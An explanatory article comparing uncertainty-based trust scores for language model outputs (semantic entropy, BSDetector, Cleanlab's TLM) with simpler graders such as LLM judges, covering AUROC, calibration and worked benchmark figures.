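# Uncertainty-based trust scores for language model outputs, compared with simpler graders

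## What a trust score is and how error detection is measured

A trust score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a program attaches to one output of a large language model (LLM). A higher number means the output is more likely to be right. An output can be an answer to a question, a summary, or a set of values the model has pulled from a document. Companies use trust scores because language models make mistakes in fluent text and often produce far more of it than staff can read.

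There are two broad ways to compute a trust score. Uncertainty-based scores use signs of the model's uncertainty, mainly whether it gives the same answer when it gets the same prompt several times. Simpler graders evaluate the output once. They include a second model that judges it, a small classifier trained to spot errors, and the original model's stated confidence. Generating repeated answers requires extra model calls, and people who build these systems disagree about whether the calls are worth the money.

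*Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025) gives a typical example. A model has to extract four fields from a sentence about a payment of $1,530.00 to Brightstone Manufacturing for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. It returns the right vendor and currency, but gives the amount as 1530.50 and the date as 2024-02-31. A calendar rule would catch the date, since February never has 31 days, but the wrong amount looks ordinary. Cleanlab, which published the article, sells a trust score called the Trustworthy Language Model. It gave the whole output 0.18, the vendor 0.99, the currency 0.98, the date 0.03 and the amount 0.16. A reviewer who sees these scores knows to check the date and amount, and can probably leave the other two fields alone.

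A fifty-cent error costs little, but Lonkar (2026) points out in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that a system can just as easily turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00, and that this mistake counts about as much as a wrong letter in prose under the usual error rates for text recognition.

### Labels, thresholds and review budgets

To test a trust score, researchers need a correctness label for each output, which is the right-or-wrong verdict they treat as the truth. For the Brightstone invoice, the label depends on whether it applies to a single field or the whole document. Two of the four fields are right, but Goh and Mueller count a document as incorrect if any field is wrong, so they would label the whole output "wrong". Free text is harder to label than a date or an amount. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination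 Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the usual options. A program can compare the output with a reference answer word by word, which takes little compute but penalises a correct paraphrase. Another LLM can instead read both and decide whether they agree, which handles paraphrase better but introduces that model's biases.

All of this happens before deployment. A score in live use can't draw on a reference answer, because a company that already had the right amounts on file would not need to extract them. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, make the same distinction between comparison with known answers, which measures how risky a model is for a given use, and live scoring, which can use only what is available at the time of generation. For systems that answer from retrieved documents, Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for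 RAG*, lists those inputs as the user's query, the retrieved text and the response.

The most common way to use a trust score is to set a threshold. If an output scores below it, the system blocks the output, escalates it or sends it to a person. With a threshold of 0.5, the Brightstone invoice goes to a person.

The other constraint is the review budget, the number or share of outputs that people can check. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models it as a queue in which reviewers check the top *B* answers and miss every wrong answer further down. The test set has 720 answers, 360 of them wrong, and in the main comparison reviewers can check 20%, or 144. Even a perfect score would therefore leave 216 wrong answers unchecked, or 60% of them, while a random queue would leave 80% on average. Scoring methods that beat a random queue fall between those two figures, and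 getting below 60% would require checking more answers.

### Uncertainty, confidence and correctness

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty from low confidence, though people often treat them as the same. Uncertainty, written U(x), depends only on the prompt x and describes how widely the model's possible answers spread. Confidence, written C(x, s), applies to a particular response s to that prompt.

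*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the distinction between uncertainty and confidence with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" nine times and "Lyon" once. The question has a single, fairly low uncertainty score, while each answer has its own confidence score, about 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon. A trust score based only on the question's uncertainty would therefore rate Lyon as highly as Paris. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found that confidence predicted more reliably whether a given response was correct.

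Neither quantity is the same as correctness. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Asking the question repeatedly can expose that kind of error. But a model that has learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it every time, and the paper states that its method does not help in that case.

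A model's answers can also differ when none of them is wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, as of 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the question and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model does not know, is the useful kind for catching errors, but a count of disagreeing answers mixes the two.

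### Measuring how well a score finds errors

The standard measure of error detection is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect output drawn at random, the correct one has the higher trust score. The AUROC is how often that bet wins. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect trust score gives 1.

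For example, if three correct outputs have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong outputs have scores of 0.6 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a correct output with a wrong one. The correct output has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half a correctly ordered pair.

The AUROC covers every possible threshold at once. Anyone who runs a real system has to pick one, and then two other measures matter. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that the threshold flags. For the same five outputs:

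| Threshold | Scores of flagged outputs | Precision | Recall | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 makes the results worse here, because the one extra output it flags is correct. When reviewers can check only a limited share of outputs, the natural measure is recall at that limit. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, reports the share of errors caught when reviewers check 10 to 30% of the answers.

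When errors are rare, a score can have a high AUROC even though most of the outputs it flags are correct. Suppose a threshold flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it flags 450 wrong and 50 correct, for a precision of 90%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, it flags 18 wrong and 98 correct, and precision drops to about 16%. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it compares one correct output with one wrong one, however many there are of each. For unbalanced data, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes a preference for the area under the precision-recall curve. This area can be computed for either class, so it matters which one a reported figure refers to. Kang and colleagues use it to measure how well a score ranks correct outputs first, which is a different and often easier task than finding a few errors.

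The last column of the table gives points on an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows accuracy on the remaining outputs as the system removes the lowest-scoring ones. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) proposed the curve in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* for classifiers that may decline to classify a sample. For the five outputs, accuracy starts at 3/5, rises to 3/4 after the first removal, falls to 2/3 when the system removes the correct output that scored 0.4, and reaches 1 after the third removal.

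One can also start from the error rate that an application can tolerate and read off the curve how many outputs must be rejected to reach it. *PredictaBoard* (2025) compares two systems at a tolerance of 20% errors, where one has to reject 80% of its cases and the other 60%. The prediction rejection ratio places the curve on a scale where 0 is random removal and 1 is an oracle that removes every wrong output before any correct one. In the example, an oracle would reach full accuracy after two removals instead of three.

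### Ranking and calibration

All of these measures depend only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct.

A score can rank outputs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose 50 correct outputs all get 0.99 and 50 wrong ones all get 0.95. The AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.97 separates the two groups perfectly. But anyone who reads the scores as probabilities will believe that each wrong output is 95% likely to be right.

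Conversely, a score can be perfectly calibrated and still not help detect errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Every answer gets the same score, so a reviewer can't use it to choose which answers to check. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same case, with a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

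Two formulas measure calibration, and lower values are better for both. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts outputs into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. In the example with 0.99 and 0.95, all the outputs fall in the top of ten equal bins, with a mean score of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.5, so the ECE is 0.47. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where 1 stands for correct and 0 for wrong. The five outputs in the table have squared differences of 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.04, which average to 0.162. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, though this does not minimise the Brier score.

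In practice, as well as in invented examples, the method that ranks answers best may not be the best calibrated. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten methods on 347,496 answers from models that write out long chains of reasoning. Classifiers that read the text of the reasoning had the best AUROC, though it was a weak 0.672. Models that took account of the structure of the reasoning had the best ECE, 0.148.

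Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the use. A team that checks the lowest-scoring 20% of its invoices needs only a good ranking. A team that wants to pay automatically whenever an invoice is at least 99% likely to be right needs scores that match how often invoices are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration for deployment, which seems too strong because poor calibration is often easier to fix. With a set of graded outputs, a team can rescale the scores to match the observed frequencies, but no rescaling that keeps the order can improve a bad ranking.

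### Families of score

What a team can compute depends on what access it has to the model and how many calls it can afford.

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns each one a probability. A trust score based on these probabilities takes the least extra computation, because it needs no further call to the model. However, some providers don't make the probabilities available. Goh and Mueller note that Anthropic does not, and they could not get them from GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro when they ran their tests in 2025.

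Repeated sampling works with any model that returns text, but it requires several extra answers per output. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) uses five, and Farquhar and colleagues use ten. A reasoning model has to generate another long chain of steps for each extra answer.

An LLM judge also needs only the text, and usually one further call, in which a model rates whether the output is correct without seeing a reference answer. Judging each field of a document separately takes more calls. According to Goh and Mueller, some Cleanlab customers with more than 50 fields per document ran into their provider's usage limits this way. Stated confidence needs no further call if the model gives it along with the answer.

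A trained checker takes work up front, because someone has to collect examples with correctness labels and train a smaller model on them. Each check is then quick. Some checkers use only text, while others use the internal activations of the model that wrote the output, which requires being able to run that model.

Uncertainty-based scores and simpler graders overlap. Chen and Mueller's method, BSDetector, combines five sampled answers with two follow-up questions that ask the model whether its original answer was correct. Those questions are effectively judge calls, and Bouchard and Chauhan discuss them under that heading. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, list stated confidence as a method of measuring uncertainty. Token probabilities belong in both groups, because they are a direct sign of the model's uncertainty and also a simple heuristic that takes one pass. The most practical way to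 divide the scores is probably by computation, separating those that need repeated answers from those that need only one.

### Where the disagreement lies

Chen and Mueller call the extra computation that uncertainty-based scores require "a worthwhile tradeoff for high-stakes applications". Goh and Mueller report that Cleanlab's score found errors better than LLM judges and token probabilities did. Both works come from Cleanlab, which sells the product, so there is reason to look for independent tests.

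Others think a simpler grader is enough. Some of their best evidence comes from *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026), a study of three reasoning models. On science and other technical subjects outside mathematics, the confidence a model stated for a single answer reached an AUROC of 0.738. Agreement among eight full answers reached 0.755, a small gain that required generating eight times as many answers.

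The same experiments support combining stated confidence with agreement. Their average, computed from just two answers, reached 0.802. Bouchard and Chauhan also favour combining scores, with weights that each team tunes on graded outputs from its own application.

The three camps disagree on five questions. Which kind of score catches more errors on the same outputs? Do the benchmarks measure that correctly, given that their labels can be wrong? Which errors does each kind miss? How much do the extra calls improve accuracy? And how should a score be used to decide whether to pay, block or review when a mistake is expensive?

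## The case for uncertainty-based scores and how they are computed

People who favour uncertainty-based scores usually start by doubting model judges, because a model that checks an answer can be wrong for the same reasons as the model that wrote it, especially if they are the same model. Chen and Mueller tested such checks by asking GPT-4 to mark trivia answers by an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. GPT-4's verdicts were right 83.67% of the time, but text-davinci-003 got 69.8% of trivia questions right in the same paper, so a judge that approved every answer would already have been right about 70% of the time. GPT-4 also rated summaries on a four-point scale. Its mean squared error against human ratings was 0.707, a typical error of about 0.84 points.

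Asking a model the same question again can reveal a mistake that nobody has recognised. When Farquhar and colleagues asked the open-weight model LLaMA 2 Chat what the protein STARD10 does, it first answered that STARD10 inhibits a signalling pathway called mTOR. Asked again, it answered that the protein regulates the cell's internal skeleton, then the exchange of DNA between chromosomes, then the breakdown of fats. The reference answer is that STARD10 transports lipids. Even a reader who knows no biology can see that the model has no stable answer. If a question has one right answer and a model gives four incompatible ones, at least three of them are wrong.

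A language model writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token and drawing one at random according to them. If the training data strongly support one answer, most of the probability goes to that answer in its various wordings, and repeated draws agree. If the data contain little on the subject, the probability spreads over several plausible answers, and the model picks one by chance. It still answers fluently, and a common explanation, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* repeats, is that training rewards fluent answers rather than well-judged abstention. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, since something as irrelevant as the random seed can change them.

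Chen and Mueller also expect that when a well-trained model gives a bad response, it was probably also likely to give different and better ones. They think this holds for inaccurate summaries and messages that stray from the user's request, as well as for wrong facts. But their experiments on detecting errors covered only question answering.

Sampling is also practical for teams that use a commercial model over the internet. They can't inspect the model's training data or change how it works, and they often have no graded answers when they start, but sampling requires none of these. Farquhar and colleagues compared their sampling measure, semantic entropy, with a logistic regression that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. The regression had to learn from labelled answers, and it did worse when those came from a different dataset than the test questions. This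 is an advantage for sampling, since warnings are most useful on unfamiliar questions.

Sampling can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, so the strength of the argument depends on how many errors are arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors are common because semantic entropy, which is suited only to those errors, beat the regression, which can in principle detect errors of any kind. This inference is reasonable for the models they tested, versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Those models are now old, and the share of arbitrary errors may well be different in current ones. They also noticed that a rival method, in which the model estimates whether its own answer is true, seemed to improve with model size.

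Cleanlab argues for its Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) by distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model*, Athalye, Mueller and colleagues (2024) write that token probabilities and a model's rating of its own answer capture only aleatoric uncertainty, which arises, for example, when a request is vague. They say TLM's score also captures epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data contained nothing similar. Cleanlab's product documentation, however, gives vague prompts as an example of the epistemic uncertainty that sampling detects. The two accounts conflict, but the labels probably matter less than whether sampling catches errors that a self-rating misses.

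### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.36, so a threshold on the product would flag many long answers just for being long. Bouchard and Chauhan use two scores that depend less on length. For an answer of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L:

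Length-normalized token probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Minimum token probability = min(p₁, p₂, …, p_L)

The first is the geometric mean of the probabilities, and the second is the probability of the least likely token.

If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.97, its length-normalized score is 0.78 and its minimum is 0.40. If the 0.40 token is instead in a 20-token answer where every other token has a probability of 0.99, the length-normalized score rises to 0.95, while the minimum is still 0.40. The length-normalized score can therefore hide one doubtful digit in a long answer. The minimum reveals it, but also drops whenever the model chooses an unusual but harmless word.

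A more basic weakness is that both scores measure uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A model that assigns a high probability to Paris being the capital of France may still divide that probability among these phrasings, so that none scores very highly.

### Agreement between samples

Sampling agreement compares an answer with others that the model gives to the same prompt. The simplest comparison is exact match, the share of samples that are identical to the original answer. It works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but it counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Comparing embeddings allows for such differences in wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. But "The payment was $1,530.00" and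 "The payment was $1,530.50" also get similar lists, so a wrong amount can count as agreement.

Chen and Mueller therefore check whether two answers contradict each other. They use a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to label pairs of statements as entailment (one implies the other), contradiction, or neutral. "The company is in Ohio" and "The company makes valves" are neutral, so a pair like this does not count against an answer. The two dollar amounts contradict each other.

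NLI models can give different results depending on which statement comes first, so Chen and Mueller run each pair in both orders and average. Let y be the original answer, y_j the j-th of m samples, and c(a, b) the probability of a contradiction when the model reads a first and b second. Then:

p_j = [c(y, y_j) + c(y_j, y)] / 2

Non-contradiction score = [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p_m)] / m

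Chen and Mueller say this takes negligible computation compared with generating the samples. Bouchard and Chauhan use the formula as a standalone score, but they advise teams that need very fast responses to avoid scores based on NLI models.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also compares samples, but it measures how widely the whole set spreads over different meanings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it, and the procedure has three steps. The model first answers the same prompt several times. An algorithm then clusters the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. Finally it computes the entropy of the clusters, where P(C) is the probability of cluster C and the sum runs over all clusters:

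Semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

In the original version, P(C) comes from adding up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the cluster. Chen and Mueller objected that these probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. Farquhar and colleagues later proposed a discrete version in which P(C) is the cluster's share of the answers, and found that it performed about as well.

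Here is the discrete version for five answers to the question about the capital of France:

| Cluster | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital Paris", "The capital is Paris" | 0.8 |
| Lyon | "Lyon" | 0.2 |

With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2), or 0.50. If all five answers meant the same, it would be 0. If they all had different meanings, it would be log 5, or 1.61, which is also the result if each wording above is treated as a separate answer. Bouchard and Chauhan turn the entropy into a score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1. Here, that gives 1 − 0.50/1.61, or 0.69. Bouchard, Chauhan and several colleagues maintain a Python package that computes scores of this kind, which they describe in *UQLM* (2026).

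Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so "Paris" and "Lyon" both get 0.69. The non-contradiction score gives the two answers different scores. Suppose the NLI model gives a non-contradiction probability of 0.98 to two answers that both mean Paris, and 0.05 to a Paris answer paired with a Lyon answer. "Paris" then scores (3 × 0.98 + 0.05)/4, or 0.75, and "Lyon" scores 0.05.

Despite this drawback, semantic entropy did well in tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran six models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790. Entropy over the exact wording reached 0.691, so clustering by meaning made a large difference. The regression on internal states reached 0.687, and P(True), a method that resembles a judge, reached 0.698. P(True) shows the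 model its answer next to some alternatives, with a few solved examples, and measures the probability that the model's next token is "True".

Clustering can go wrong when answers differ only in their level of detail. One test question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm put the answers in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. The distinction would matter for some questions, but the entailment test can't identify which ones.

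Long texts are even harder to score, because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who are on Wikipedia but not widely covered elsewhere, and split the texts into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A claim's uncertainty score was the average entropy of the answers across its questions. This score had a higher AUROC than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it required many more model calls.

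### BSDetector step by step

Chen and Mueller call BSDetector's two parts observed consistency (O), which measures agreement between samples, and self-reflection certainty (S), which is the model's rating of its own answer.

The model first answers the user's prompt as usual. The user sees this answer, and BSDetector scores it. In the experiments, the temperature was 0, so the model picked the most probable token each time.

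The model then answers the question five more times at temperature 1, which makes the answers vary. These calls use a different prompt, which tells the model to explain its reasoning step by step before answering. Chen and Mueller also tried adding invented context to the prompt or asking the model to play a character, but asking for reasoning worked best.

An NLI model compares each of the five samples with the original answer in both orders, as described above, and the result is a similarity s between 0 and 1. NLI models can be unreliable on single words, so BSDetector adds an exact-match term r, which is 1 if the sample and the original answer are identical and 0 otherwise. Each sample gets

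o = 0.8s + 0.2r

and O is the average of the five values.

For the second part, the model sees the question and the proposed answer, writes a short analysis, and then chooses between "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure". It is then asked whether it is really sure and chooses again. "Correct" counts as 1, "I am not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and S is the average of the two scores. Chen and Mueller chose this format because models asked for a number from 0 to 100 nearly always gave one above 90.

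The final score is

C = 0.7O + 0.3S

The procedure takes eight calls to the language model, including the one for the original answer. Chen and Mueller fixed the weights in advance for all their experiments. The first weight, 0.7, should be smaller the more one trusts the model's self-reflection, because a larger first weight leaves less for S, but they write that it should be larger.

Suppose four of the five samples agree with the original answer, each with s = 0.95 and r = 1, and the fifth contradicts it, with s = 0.10 and r = 0. The four agreeing samples each get 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96, and the fifth gets 0.08, so O is 0.784. If the model first chooses "correct" and then "not sure", S is 0.75. The score is 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.77. The table compares this with three other cases that use the same values for agreement and contradiction.

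| Samples | Self-reflection | O | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agree, one contradicts | "Correct", "not sure" | 0.784 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| All five repeat a wrong answer | "Correct" twice | 0.96 | 1 | 0.97 |
| All five repeat a wrong answer | "Incorrect" twice | 0.96 | 0 | 0.67 |
| All five contradict the answer | "Correct" twice | 0.08 | 1 | 0.36 |

The wrong answer in the second row scores higher than the answer in the first row, which may well be right. Chen and Mueller included self-reflection partly because a model might repeat the same nonsensical answer each time, and agreement would not expose the error. But self-reflection has a weight of only 0.3, so a consistently repeated error still scores at least 0.67 even if the model rejects its own answer twice, as the third row shows.

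### How BSDetector did in tests

Chen and Mueller tested the method on text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. GSM8K and SVAMP contain grade-school arithmetic word problems, CSQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and TriviaQA contains open trivia questions. They also checked the TriviaQA answers by hand, since the reference answers don't cover every valid response. The figures below are AUROCs. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide token probabilities, so it has no likelihood score.

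| Model | Dataset | Likelihood | Sampling alone | Self-reflection alone | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 0.647 | 0.614 | 0.521 | 0.867 |
| text-davinci-003 | CSQA | 0.490 | 0.540 | 0.539 | 0.743 |
| text-davinci-003 | SVAMP | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.619 | 0.936 |
| text-davinci-003 | TriviaQA | 0.708 | 0.769 | 0.653 | 0.828 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | n/a | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
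| GPT-3.5 Turbo | CSQA | n/a | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | SVAMP | n/a | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | TriviaQA | n/a | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

BSDetector scored highest in every row, often by a wide margin. With GPT-3.5, it reached 0.951 on GSM8K, against 0.831 for self-reflection alone, and 0.817 on TriviaQA, against 0.655.

The table gives less support to the idea that sampling beats judging. On arithmetic, GPT-3.5's self-reflection was far better than sampling alone, but it was worse on the other two datasets and no better than guessing on CSQA. The "sampling alone" scores also come from a weak version of sampling that leaves out the exact-match term and the request for step-by-step reasoning.

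That request turns out to matter a great deal. Chen and Mueller varied the method to see what each part contributed, with the following AUROCs for GPT-3.5:

| Version | GSM8K | CSQA | SVAMP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 5 samples | 0.951 | 0.769 | 0.927 | 0.817 |
| 10 samples | 0.961 | 0.802 | 0.937 | 0.814 |
| No reasoning prompt | 0.837 | 0.665 | 0.882 | 0.792 |
| Similarity from shared words | 0.896 | 0.857 | 0.917 | 0.650 |
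| Similarity from embeddings | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.888 | 0.642 |
| NLI model without exact match | 0.892 | 0.727 | 0.901 | 0.794 |

Without the reasoning prompt, the AUROC on GSM8K falls to 0.837, almost the same as the 0.831 for self-reflection alone. Chen and Mueller attribute the prompt's benefit to more diverse samples. For arithmetic, another explanation seems at least as likely. The original answer came from a prompt that did not ask for reasoning, and on GSM8K it was right only 47% of the time. The five samples did include reasoning, so many of them were probably better answers. BSDetector would then be comparing a quick answer with five more careful ones, which is a good way to find errors but isn't quite the same as measuring uncertainty. A reasoning model already works through the steps in its original answer, so it may not get this part of the gain.

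The same explanation fits another experiment, in which Chen and Mueller generated five candidate answers and kept the one with the highest score. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47.47% to 69.44%, using about ten times the computation. On CSQA, where step-by-step reasoning presumably helps less, accuracy rose only from 72.72% to 73.22%.

Using ten samples instead of five improved three of the four results, with the largest gain on CSQA. Chen and Mueller write that ten samples were better on every dataset, but their figure for TriviaQA is slightly lower with ten. They used five because of the cost.

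The best way to compare answers depended on the kind of answer. Counting shared words worked poorly on trivia, where the same fact can be written in many ways, but on CSQA it scored 0.857, compared with 0.769 for BSDetector's own measure. CSQA answers are very short, and Chen and Mueller had warned that NLI models are unreliable on such text. Exact match would have suited CSQA better, but it makes up only a fifth of BSDetector's similarity score for each sample.

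### From BSDetector to the Trustworthy Language Model

Cleanlab launched TLM in April 2024 as a commercial service based on this research. According to Athalye and colleagues, the service calls a base model several times to reflect on the answer, check the consistency of alternative answers and compute probabilities. In Cleanlab's own tests at launch, TLM ranked answers better than token probabilities or the model's self-rating did. The hosted service takes eight samples by default instead of five, and customers can lower the number to save time and money.

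According to Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM*, the score includes token probabilities when TLM writes the answer itself, but not when a customer submits an answer written by another model or a person. The same answer can therefore get different scores in the two cases. Scores also vary a little because the samples are random.

When TLM scores an answer from elsewhere, the samples come from its own base model, by default the small GPT-4.1 mini, which may not be the model that wrote the answer. If the two models differ, the score depends on whether the base model would have given a similar answer. This may be a useful check, but it is closer to a second opinion than to a measurement of the original model's uncertainty. The argument that a model's changing answers indicate its uncertainty no longer applies directly.

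Cleanlab tells customers to give TLM the same prompt that produced the answer, including any retrieved documents, and to leave out evaluation instructions, which the service writes itself. Providing the full prompt makes sense for sampling, since the base model has to repeat the original task and needs all the material to do it properly.

TLM can also explain low scores. Cleanlab's *Advanced Usage* lists the possible reasons: the model nearly gave a contradictory answer, it found an error on reflection, the request was unclear or beyond its knowledge, or the text was unlike its training data. In one example, a user asks for the ISBN of R. F. Kuang's novel *Katabasis*. TLM scores its own answer 0.41 and explains that the number belongs to another of Kuang's books and *Katabasis* does not seem to exist. In fact, Kuang published it in 2025. The low score was a useful warning, but the explanation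 came from the same kind of fallible model as the answer. Cleanlab advises treating a strange explanation as a further reason not to trust the output.

For structured outputs, TLM also scores each field, as it did for the Brightstone invoice. BSDetector would have given only one score for the whole output.

Cleanlab's TLM code is now public. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as created on 17 December 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Users run it with their own access to a language model. Cleanlab's *Quickstart* shows it scoring two answers to a question about which month comes first in the year. "January" gets 0.99, and "February", which was typed in by hand, gets about 0.00000003.

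A few weeks later Handshake, which runs a career network and supplies training data to AI companies, acquired Cleanlab. Northcutt (2026) announced the sale on 28 January in *Letter from the CEO* and wrote that the team would now work on data for training frontier models. He promised that Cleanlab's older package for finding errors in datasets would remain open source. The letter contains no such promise about TLM, though the licence lets others keep using and changing the code that is already public.

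The open-source version still has BSDetector's two main parts, consistency checking and self-reflection. Cleanlab's settings page, *Config*, lists one group of options for the samples used to check consistency and another for self-reflection. A further option adds an evaluation of the prompt to the final score. The page describes self-reflection as prompting an "LLM-as-judge", so the score that Cleanlab recommends over LLM judges itself uses one. The page does not give the weights for combining the parts, so we can't assume they are still 0.7 and 0.3.

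The comparison of answers has changed more. The hosted service uses an NLI model by default, as BSDetector did, but the open-source options in Cleanlab's *Types* don't include one. The software chooses a measure according to the task: shared words for structured outputs, embeddings for classification, and a measure called "statement" (formerly "discrepancy") for ordinary questions. The hosted documentation describes the discrepancy measure as a model-based analysis of how answers differ. Choosing by task fits Chen and Mueller's finding that no single measure was best on all four datasets. It also makes the method they tested a predecessor of the current software, so judging how well TLM works requires tests of TLM itself.

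## The case for simpler graders and how they work

One test answer in Sardana's benchmark explains nitrogen fixation in simple words. According to the retrieved text, the bacteria responsible live in the roots of legumes, but the answer puts them in the roots of corn and wheat. If the model misreads the text the same way every time, more samples will only repeat the mistake. A grader that compares the answer with the text can still detect it, because comparing two texts is a different task from writing an explanation.

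Probably the strongest argument for simpler graders is that a judge used alone can give a score of 0 to an error that every sample repeats. BSDetector gives the model's check of its own answer too little weight to bring the score of such an error down to a low value.

Simpler graders are also cheap and fast. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-6-sol judged 2,675 answers against their source documents. Each verdict took about two seconds and cost about 0.4 cents. BSDetector, by contrast, needs seven extra model calls for each answer.

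A judge can also output a written objection ("the text mentions only legumes"), which a reviewer can check in seconds. When a better model comes out, a team can upgrade its judge by changing one line of code.

### Judge prompts

Sardana used a five-point prompt that also appears in Cleanlab's earlier tests, described in *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude* (Goh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The judge reads the question, the answer and, in a RAG system, the retrieved text. It writes a short explanation, then rates its confidence that the answer is "good and accurate" from 1 (none) through 3 (moderate) to 5 (extreme). Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 turns the rating into a trust score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

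The scale's wording mixes relevance with accuracy. Level 1 describes off-topic answers, while level 3 describes answers that seem "reasonably accurate" but could be improved. An invoice amount with one incorrect digit is on-topic but completely wrong, so it has no obvious place on this scale.

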